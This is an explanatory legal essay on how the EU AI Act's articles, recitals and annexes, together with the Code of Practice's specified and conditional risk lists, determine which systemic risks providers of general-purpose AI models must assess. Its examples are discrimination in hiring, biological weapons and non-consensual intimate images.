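# How the Placement and Wording of Risk Categories Affect What AI Providers Assess

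## The duty to assess systemic risk and the texts that list the risks

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations have begun to apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applications. One chapter covers the models on which such products are built. It requires the companies that develop the most capable of these models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks".

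One article of the Act defines systemic risks in general terms, a paragraph of its preamble gives examples, and an appendix to a voluntary code of practice singles out four. There is no single authoritative list, and the entries range from fairly precise to very loose. Where a risk appears and how it is worded may therefore affect whether a company must assess it and whether the company does so.

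### Which models the duty covers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, whether or not it has an office in the EU.

Every provider has some duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. Extra safety duties apply only to the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the Act's wording as at 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can make this decision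 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it applies the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. These include the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of a model above this threshold can still try to convince the Commission that the model presents no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In July 2025 CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the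 systemic-risk class, though newer models have since overtaken all four.

Article 51 reads as though high-impact capabilities were enough to put a model in the class of models with systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the model must also exhibit systemic risk as the Act defines it. Otherwise, they point out, a very capable model with near-perfect guardrails would be included for its capability alone. This matters less than it might seem, because a model above the computing threshold is in the class until its provider shows otherwise.

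### What counts as a systemic risk

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) has several conditions. To see how they work, suppose that a model marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names, and that several hundred recruitment firms have built their screening tools on it.

The risk must be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which means through the companies that build on the model and on to their customers. The recruitment case easily meets this condition. Hacker and colleagues give a similar example, in which one leading model's biased outputs spread into hiring, lending and content moderation because all three rely on it.

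The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", arising either from the models' reach or from harm to fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or society as a whole. The harm may have happened already or be one that a provider could reasonably foresee. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so the recruitment case affects one of these interests. It is less clear whether a violation of rights is in itself an impact on a market. On a narrow reading, which fits the Act's legal basis in the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, only economic effects count. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal construct founded partly on fundamental rights, though they concede that the wording does not settle the question. Biased hiring distorts a labour market, so it might qualify on either reading, but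 a chatbot that routinely demeans a minority would be less likely to qualify on the narrow one.

Most of the difficulty lies in the requirement that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. But older and weaker models discriminate too, so it is not obvious what could be specific to the newest ones. Hacker and colleagues work through three possible meanings:

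- "Risk" could mean a category, such as discrimination or help with cyberattacks. Many risks would then drop out of the definition, because weaker models already pose risks of the same kind.
- "Risk" could mean a level of risk, that is, the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is how Article 3(2) defines the word. A risk would then qualify if the most advanced models raise that level significantly above what weaker models produce.
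- It could be enough that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if weaker ones share it. Ordinary text generation would then count, and large-scale discrimination would come in without trouble.

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but they conclude that the comparison of risk levels prevails in law. According to *Recital 110*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble that gives examples of systemic risks, such risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if mundane text generation were one of them. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also support this reading. It is the view of three academics, not a court ruling, but the Act's wording supports it well.

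In the recruitment case, a provider could admit that its new model is biased but deny that this creates a systemic risk, arguing that its old model was just as biased. A regulator might reply that employers hand more decisions to a better model. If the old model wrongly marked down 2 in every 100 applicants and screened 10,000 people, it harmed 200 of them. A new model with half that error rate that screens a million applicants harms 10,000. It remains open whether such an increase is "specific" to the model's capabilities or merely a result of its popularity.

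### What a provider must do

*Article 55*, an annotated copy of the provision published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists four duties in its first paragraph. A provider must evaluate its model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

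The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development, release and use, but Article 55 lists no specific risks. To find out whether discrimination, power cuts or biological weapons fall under the duty, a provider has to go to the definition of systemic risk, and from there to other texts.

One of these is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months at the Commission's request, according to a statement by the drafting chairs on the Future of Life Institute's website. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Providers that have signed the Code (signatories) commit to writing a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks, and to sending the AI Office a report on each model before they release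 it. Under the Code, they always assess four specified risks, and other risks only if their own analysis identifies them as systemic.

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", although CSET and Hacker and colleagues use that phrase. Article 55(2) reserves the presumption for compliance with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that uses neither must show other adequate means of compliance. The Code's objectives also state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

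### When the duties began and what a breach can cost

The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2027 to adapt those models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. The AI Office used that time to collect information from providers and to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with them about how to improve their risk assessments.

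The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to mitigate a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. It still describes the dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

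A few days earlier, on 27 July 2026, a package of amendments had entered into force. The amendments, whose official text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delay the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. They do not change the definition of systemic risk, the classification of models, the four duties or the fines for model providers.

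The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes 500 million euros. *Article 101* requires the European Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently before imposing a fine. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading answers to a request for information or refuses access to its model. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

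### Where one risk appears

Large-scale discrimination, the risk in the recruitment case, appears in some of these texts and not in others.

| Place | What the place contains | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) of the Act | The definition of systemic risk | Absent by name; "fundamental rights" appears |
| Recital 110 of the Act | Reasons and examples, in the preamble | Present twice, as "discriminatory content" and as "harmful bias and discrimination" |
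| Annex XIII of the Act | Criteria for classifying models | Absent |
| Measure 2.1 of the Code | The procedure for identifying systemic risks | Absent; the measure refers to the appendices |
| Appendix 1.1 of the Code | Five broad types of risk, with examples | Present, as "non-discrimination" among the examples |
| Appendix 1.3 of the Code | Possible sources of systemic risk | Present, as "discriminatory bias" among the tendencies of models |
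| Appendix 1.4 of the Code | The four specified risks | Absent |

The sharpest contrast is between Recital 110 and Appendix 1.4. The recital lists discrimination in the same sentence as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control over models. Appendix 1.4 has entries for the other three, but its fourth entry is harmful manipulation rather than discrimination. That entry mentions exploitation "based on protected characteristics", but it concerns attempts to distort what people believe or do, and a model that ranks applicants by the sound of their names makes no such attempt.

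These places also differ in legal weight, since an article can impose a duty by itself and a recital cannot.

### Binding in law and assessed in fact

For each risk in the table, whether the law requires a provider to assess it is a separate question from whether the provider does so.

Suppose a town requires a bell on every bicycle but does not require cyclists to wear helmets. Many bicycles have no bell, because the police seldom check and riders do not miss it. Many cyclists still wear helmets, because they have seen an accident or their cycling club insists. In this town, neither the law nor the cyclists' habits would be a reliable guide to the other.

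The same can happen with AI models. A provider may fail to assess large-scale discrimination despite a legal duty to do so, perhaps because no text specifies what an adequate assessment would contain. Another may spend months testing for a danger it has no legal duty to assess, because its customers ask about it or its researchers are worried.

Outsiders can read the law, but it is harder for them to find out what providers do, because the full model reports go to the AI Office and not to the public. CSET notes that signatories need to publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the EU market, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

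## What legal force an article, a recital and an annex have

An EU regulation begins with a preamble, whose numbered paragraphs, called recitals, give the legislators' reasons. The articles, which EU lawyers call the enacting terms, come next, followed by any annexes, which usually hold technical detail. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, had 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes. Its examples of systemic risk are in a recital and its criteria for classifying models are in an annex, so a provider needs to know the legal force of each part to work out what it must assess.

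### Recitals do not create duties or exceptions

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has settled the status of recitals in a series of cases, several of them about farming.

The Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998) arose from a Swedish criminal trial over semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often need a Caesarean delivery. Sweden prosecuted the seller, the farmer and the inseminator, partly because its rules prohibited breeding that was likely to make animals suffer. However, an EU directive barred member states from prohibiting the use of semen from pure-bred bulls that another member state had accepted after official tests, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. The directive's fourth recital stated that male breeding animals must come with guarantees that they are free from hereditary defects, and the Swedish court asked whether this allowed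 Sweden to make an exception. Although the recital used the word "must" twice, the Court of Justice answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the directive's provisions.

The Court of Justice's *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) states the rule more fully. A German company had exported cheese and received an export refund, a subsidy that covered the gap between EU and world prices. The customs office later demanded the money back because the cheese was for processing. According to a recital in the regulation that set the refunds, their level was calculated for products "intended for direct consumption", and the German court asked whether this excluded cheese for processing. The Court of Justice replied that a recital cannot justify departing from a provision or interpreting it "in a manner clearly contrary to" its wording. The cheese could qualify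 if it matched one of the product codes in the regulation's annex.

In both of these cases a recital might have taken something away, whereas *Puppinck*, decided in 2019, raised the question of whether a recital could add a duty. *The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative* (Vogiatzis, 2020) recounts the dispute. The organisers of a petition with more than a million signatures had asked the EU to stop funding activities that presuppose the destruction of human embryos, and the European Commission had declined. An article required the Commission to set out "its legal and political conclusions" on such a petition. A recital added the word "separately", and the organisers argued that the Commission had broken the law by mixing the two. The Court held that the word meant only that both kinds of conclusion had to appear, and that failing to separate them was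 no ground for annulling the Commission's reply.

*Puppinck* is the closest of these cases to an AI provider's situation. If Recital 110 mentions a risk outside the definition in Article 3(65), the recital cannot extend the Article 55 duty to that risk.

### How recitals affect interpretation

Recitals are not binding, but courts regularly use them. The explanatory notes to the United Kingdom's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018) describe how courts usually interpret EU legislation. A court starts with the words of the provision and usually stops there if they are clear. If they are ambiguous, it can look for the law's purpose in the recitals, examine the law's legal basis or compare the versions in other languages.

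Suppose a town bans "vehicles" from a park, and the preamble explains that engine noise disturbs nesting birds. A court could use the preamble to let cyclists in, because it is unclear whether a bicycle is a vehicle. The driver of an electric car could not rely on the preamble, because the car is plainly a vehicle even though it is almost silent.

Courts also try to read a recital and an article so that they agree. In *Nilsson* the Court of Justice found no contradiction between the recital and the article, because the system of official tests was the directive's way of keeping hereditary defects out of cattle breeds. In the same judgment, the Court accepted a non-binding international recommendation on the treatment of cattle as an aid to interpreting the convention behind it. The Code and the Commission's guidelines are also non-binding and may influence how a court reads the AI Act.

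The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), which the legal services of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission wrote for their drafters, requires recitals to give concise reasons for the main provisions and to contain no "normative provisions or political exhortations". Recitals must use non-mandatory language, so that nobody confuses them with the articles. The reasons they give let people see how an institution has used its powers and let the Court review what it did.

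Legislators do not always follow this advice. Some recitals contain detailed instructions that appear in no article, perhaps because a point that could not win a majority as a binding rule was acceptable in the preamble. Such a recital stays in the law, but breaking the drafting rules does not make it binding. Klimas and Vaiciukaite (2008) point out in *The Law of Recitals In European Community Legislation* that recitals as such go against the principles of some styles of legislation.

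### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes about people without human involvement, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where the law allows such decisions, Article 22(3) generally gives the person "at least" the right to have a human step in, to express a view and to contest the outcome. Recital 71 repeats these safeguards and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

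Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this right existed. Sceptics pointed out that the legislators had left explanation out of the article's list of safeguards, so relying on the recital would add a duty that the article did not contain. Others replied that the words "at least" leave the list open. They also relied on Article 15(1)(h), which lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) still described the right's existence as contested, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) called it implicit.

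In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because she failed an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why. The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, since people need to understand a decision before they can contest it under Article 22. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

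The sceptics were therefore right that the recital could not create a right to an explanation, but the right their opponents argued for does exist, because Article 15 supports it. That article's conditions apply, so people have to ask for the explanation, for instance. The GDPR had applied since May 2018, so companies went almost seven years without an authoritative answer. A company that ignored Recital 71 in 2019 because recitals are not binding would have been right about the doctrine but could still have breached Article 15.

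### Annexes bind through the articles

Annexes, by contrast, are part of the law itself. According to the Joint Practical Guide, an annex is "by its very nature an integral part of the act", and drafters need not say so in the articles. They use annexes for bulky or technical material, such as product lists, tables and testing methods. An article must refer clearly to each annex, and an annex must not contain any right or duty that the articles do not set out.

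An annex therefore supplies the content of a duty that an article creates. In the cheese case, an article provided for refunds and the annex determined which cheeses could receive them. *Nilsson* illustrates this even better, because a recital and an annex both dealt with hereditary defects. The recital stated that bulls should be free of them. Under the annex to a related decision, officially appointed bodies define such defects together with the breeders' organisations, and the defects must be published. The Court of Justice concluded from the annex that only the country that had accepted the breed could define its defects. Sweden could not rely on the recital, and it lost partly because of the annex.

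Annexes are also easier to update. The Commission can amend an annex without a new law from the Parliament and the Council if an article gives it that power. The AI Act does so, within limits, for the two annexes relevant here, Annex III and Annex XIII.

### A binding list with a way out

Annex III lists uses of AI in areas such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and migration. Under Article 6(2), an AI system for one of these uses "shall be considered" high-risk, and its provider has to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. In the example of the model that marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names, a binding annex therefore covers the use of the finished screening product, but only a recital names discrimination as a risk of the underlying model.

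The list is less strict than it looks. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The article describes four situations in which this can be so:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
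- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that puts CVs into a uniform layout before a recruiter reads them would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants would not. The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability.

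The provider makes this assessment itself, before any authority sees the product. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act rests on an abstract assessment of risk by the legislators and the Commission, but leaves part of the concrete assessment to companies because many of its criteria are abstract. Two companies selling similar recruitment software could reach opposite conclusions about whether it "materially" influences hiring, each with a reasonable argument.

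Two duties limit this freedom. The provider must document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request, and it must register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The law that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026 retains a registration duty for providers that consider their systems exempt, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). Without registration, a regulator or a rejected applicant would have little reason to suspect that a company had exempted itself.

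This law, a package of amendments, also postponed the high-risk requirements. For systems in Annex III, they apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Until then, recruitment software can be listed in a binding annex without its developer having to meet the high-risk requirements. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, by contrast, already have a binding duty to assess risks, but no binding list of which risks to assess.

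### Recital 110

Recital 110 has two differently worded lists. In the first, systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" negative effects such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second contains risks to which "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention", including biological weapons, cyberattacks, and bias and discrimination.

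The first list is worded more strongly because it gives the legislators' own view of what systemic risks include, while the second reports what others have found worth watching. A lawyer could therefore argue that discriminatory content has slightly better support in the recital than biological weapons do, which is the reverse of how the Code treats them. A court would probably give this argument little weight, since it would look to Article 3(65) first and few people doubt that help with biological weapons threatens public security. Still, the argument is a reason not to rank risks by how often or how prominently the recital mentions them.

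The recital matters most where the definition is unclear, especially in its condition that a risk must be specific to advanced capabilities. A court that follows *Nilsson* would look for a reading under which the article and the recital agree. This counts against excluding every type of risk that weaker models share, since many of the risks in Recital 110 would then fall outside the definition. Comparing levels of risk, which Hacker and colleagues consider correct in law, avoids this problem and is compatible with the definition's wording. A provider would have a weak case for claiming that discrimination can never be a systemic risk.

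A provider would have a better case if it claimed that discrimination by its own model is not a systemic risk. Recital 110 begins by stating that general-purpose models "could pose" systemic risks, and it cannot remove the article's conditions, which the model in the recruitment example would still have to meet. In practice, a provider would struggle to know whether its model meets them without investigating. The recital can be evidence that the risk was foreseeable, which makes a failure to investigate at all harder to defend.

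Recital 110 does not mention the environmental effects of AI models, one of the three contested examples that Hacker and colleagues examine. But its list is open, so a provider would still have to ask whether those effects meet the definition.

It is unclear whether the Act's rules on general-purpose models cover biological models such as ESM3, which generates proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that Recital 99 is concerned with human-language models, but that Recital 110's reference to lower barriers to weapons development suggests the legislators were thinking more broadly. This is a legitimate use of a recital because the text is ambiguous, but the inference is fairly weak. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen also lowers those barriers, so the passage makes sense without biological models. Article 3(63) also requires a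 general-purpose model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and a list of dangers does not help a protein model meet that condition.

The EU could have put the AI Act's examples in an article, as it did with the risk categories in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 34(1) of that law lists four categories of systemic risk that very large platforms must assess, including negative effects on fundamental rights. A platform that leaves out that category has to argue against the text of an article, whereas an AI provider that leaves out discrimination can at least argue that the AI Act's definition doesn't cover it. The Joint Practical Guide gives one reason to keep examples out of articles: illustrative clauses "may give rise to interpretation problems". The AI Act has its examples in the preamble, but interpretation problems have still arisen.

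### Annex XIII

Annex XIII is binding, but it lists criteria for classifying models, not risks. The criteria cover a model's capabilities, its users, and technical features such as the number of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training), the size and quality of the training data, and the types of input and output. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

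The annex is addressed to the Commission, which "shall take into account" these criteria when it decides whether to put a model in the systemic-risk class, so a provider cannot breach the annex. Some of the criteria, such as a model's autonomy and its access to tools, resemble the sources of risk in Recital 110, and a careful provider may well study them. But if a provider never considers what its model's access to tools could lead to, any breach would be of Article 55.

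The annex affects providers indirectly. When the Commission classifies a model under it, the model's provider must meet all the duties in Article 55. A provider that disagrees can go to court, but it may struggle to win on the substance. Vogiatzis reports that in *Puppinck* the EU courts checked the Commission's political and complex assessments only for "manifest errors". Weighing several technical criteria looks like a complex assessment too. A decision that ignored a listed criterion would be easier to challenge, since the Commission must consider each one.

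### "Shall", "should" and "take into account"

A provider cannot breach a recital, even if the recital contains the word "must", as the one in *Nilsson* did. An article or annex can impose a binding duty, and its wording determines whether it does, who has the duty and how much freedom it leaves.

In English, EU legislators use "shall" to impose a duty. French texts generally use the present tense instead, so the word itself has no special power. The Joint Practical Guide cites an article in one regulation under which EU institutions and national authorities "should" set an example by specifying eco-labelled products. The guide comments that this expresses a desire and imposes no obligation on anyone, even though it was among the binding provisions of a binding law.

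An article can also bind one party but not another. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act only encourages voluntary compliance with the high-risk requirements for AI systems outside the high-risk class. The authorities must encourage this, but companies can decline.

"Take into account" means that the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, but the criteria do not determine the result. The Commission may decide that a model with many business users does not belong in the class, or that one with few does.

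Article 55 uses the strongest verb, since providers "shall" assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. The duty is firm, but the term "systemic risk" is vague. The Joint Practical Guide warns drafters that the Court may interpret unclear provisions restrictively, so ambiguous wording chosen to settle a negotiation can have the opposite effect to the one its supporters intended. If the Court interpreted the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) this way, providers would have to assess fewer risks than a reader of Recital 110 would expect.

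## Specified and conditional risks in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice turns the duty in Article 55 into a procedure that signatories follow before they put a model on the market. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that a provider must always treat as systemic, and a larger number, including large-scale discrimination, that it must consider but may set aside.

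### How a provider identifies systemic risks

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, every signatory assesses the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise when a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
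- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

The drafters already applied the criteria that providers use for other risks when they chose these four, so a provider cannot reapply those criteria and reach a different answer.

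For any other risk, the provider has to do this work itself, starting with a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk, one for each interest in the Act's definition. It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, harm to mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images.

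When compiling the list, the provider must consider research and incident data, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office could therefore influence which risks providers list. If it published evidence that a family of models ranks job applicants by ethnic origin, signatories with similar models would find it hard to justify leaving discrimination off their lists.

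Next, the provider analyses each risk on the list. Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential characteristics", the conditions in the Act's definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the Union market, and spread at scale. It also lists six "contributing characteristics": growing with a model's capabilities, growing with its reach, materialising quickly, setting off other risks, being hard to reverse, and allowing a few people to do disproportionate harm. Appendix 1.3 adds possible sources of risk, such as a model's access to tools, its biases and its number of users.

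The provider then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and the Code has no scoring system for this. A risk that lacks any of the three essential characteristics presumably does not qualify, because the Act's definition requires all of them. But the appendix has no guidance on how much the contributing characteristics should count in a doubtful case. If the provider decides that a conditional risk is not systemic, the Code requires no further analysis of it until the provider repeats the procedure.

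### What identification leads to

The provider analyzes every identified risk the same way, whether it is specified or conditional. It writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers evidence, runs state-of-the-art tests on the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It keeps monitoring the risk after release.

The treatment differs again when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. For this decision, Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers, which are levels that a model can reach. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The drafters once gave the example of a cyber offence tier that a model would reach if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's cyber organisation, at no greater cost than human experts.

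Providers must use tiers for the four specified risks. Tiers are also the default for conditional risks, but a provider may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers are not suitable. The provider decides whether they are suitable, and it must describe and justify its criteria in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted.

If a provider sets tiers for a risk, its framework must also outline the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Neither requirement applies if the provider uses other criteria for the risk.

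Capability tiers suit cyberattacks fairly well, since a tester can set a model progressively harder hacking tasks, but they suit discrimination less well. Appendix 1.3 classes discriminatory bias as a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do, and a tier may include propensities only in addition to capabilities. A provider that identified discrimination as a systemic risk could reasonably argue for using other criteria, such as a maximum gap between the scores of otherwise identical applicants.

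The provider must leave a safety margin whichever criteria it uses, and it may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

### What to do in cases of doubt

In recital (g) of the chapter, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to ignore a possible danger. They also accept that they should project current adoption rates and research trends forward when they identify systemic risks. A provider would therefore have trouble dismissing the risk of discrimination merely because few recruiters use its model today.

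Under recital (i), signatories in doubt about Appendix 1 interpret it "in good faith", in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. Good faith rules out a reading adopted only to save work, but not a sincere belief that the definition is narrow. The reference to the definition also doesn't help a provider that is unsure how to interpret the definition itself.

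More usefully, the same recital requires signatories to read the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. If the Office explained how to tell whether discrimination is specific to high-impact capabilities, signatories would have to follow that explanation when applying Appendix 1.

### Three risks in the procedure

The table marks the decisions by which a provider can end its inquiry into three risks.

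| Decision that ends the inquiry | Biological weapons | Large-scale discrimination | Non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk does not belong on the initial list | Not available | Available but hard to defend | Available if the model cannot produce images |
| The risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities | Not available | Available and open to dispute | Available, with a fairly strong case |
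| The risk has no significant impact on the Union market | Not available | Available on a narrow reading, with a weak case | Available on a narrow reading |
| The impact cannot spread at scale | Not available | Hard to defend for a widely used model | Hard to defend for a widely used image model |
| The risk is acceptable | Available after full analysis | Available after full analysis | Available after full analysis |

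Even if a provider is convinced that its model knows too little to help anyone make a biological weapon, it must still write scenarios, test the model and set risk tiers. The work can be modest, since recital (a) allows a less advanced method if it conclusively rules the risk out. The provider can also do without independent external evaluators if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. It has considerable discretion over where to draw the tiers and how much risk to accept. But it can stop only after it has reached a conclusion about the risk, and it must justify that conclusion to the AI Office in its report on the model.

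A model that marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names poses a risk of large-scale discrimination. Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination among its examples, so the provider would struggle to leave this risk off its own list of risks.

The provider has the best chance of stopping at the first essential characteristic, by arguing that its previous model was just as biased. Hacker and colleagues consider a comparison of risk levels correct in law, and under that comparison the provider would need figures to support its argument.

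Such figures could be unfavourable to the provider. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the European office of the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology, cites research on how language models treat African-American English. As models grew larger, they could become both better at understanding the dialect and more prejudiced against it. A provider that found this pattern in its own models would have to accept that the risk rises with capability. If it found that bias stayed level or fell, it could stop its assessment there.

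Wider use of a model would not by itself make a risk systemic. A risk's growth with the model's reach is only a contributing characteristic, while the essential one concerns the model's capabilities. A provider could therefore concede that its new model harms far more applicants because far more employers use it, and still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

The other two essential characteristics would be of little use to the provider, since the recruitment case probably has both.

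**Non-consensual intimate images** are sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent. A provider could leave this risk off its list if its model handles only text and can't use tools. A text model that can operate an image program might produce such images indirectly, and Appendix 1.3 lists tool use as a source of risk.

The provider of an image model has to list the risk, since Appendix 1.1 names it, but could then argue that people already make these images with older and weaker tools. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from a coalition of organisations and academics, counts such images among the harms of general-purpose AI that are "already well established". This shows that the risk is foreseeable, but also suggests that it doesn't depend on the newest capabilities. A regulator would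 have to show that the newest models make the risk significantly worse, perhaps because their images are more convincing or take less skill to make.

The images have several contributing characteristics. They spread quickly, are almost impossible to withdraw, and let one person harm many others. But these cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic. The provider could also use the narrow reading of "impact on the Union market" more successfully than in the recruitment case, because the harm is mainly to people's privacy and dignity. Of the three risks, a provider could most easily end the inquiry early for this one.

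### From six risks to four

The position of discrimination in the Code changed over three drafts and the final text, and the drafters did not always treat it as a conditional risk.

| Version | Number of risks always assessed | Large-scale discrimination | Non-consensual intimate images | Risk tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Always assessed | An open question | Tiers of severity for dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk |
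| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Always assessed | Signatories "commit to considering" them | Compulsory for every identified risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Listed "for potential consideration" | Listed "for potential consideration" | Compulsory for the four risks only |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | An example that signatories "will draw upon" | An example that signatories "will draw upon" | Compulsory for the four, default for other identified risks |

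The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had a separate entry for the automation of AI research, which the drafters later moved into the loss of control category. They also asked for views on how to deal with non-consensual intimate images and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made the entry on discrimination more precise. The entry covered illegal discrimination that results from a model's propensities, for instance when many organisations use the model for high-stakes automated decisions, and excluded intentional misuse. The drafters explained that they had chosen the five risks based on the Act's definition and on whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether methods for assessing it existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether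 the model's developer was in a position to assess it. They evidently thought at this point that discrimination met these criteria.

In a note added to this draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the term "systemic risk" has to mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. But the list stayed in the Code, and putting it in a voluntary document is a weakness. For example, Meta, which declined to sign, has the same duty under Article 55 as the signatories, but it never agreed to the four specified risks.

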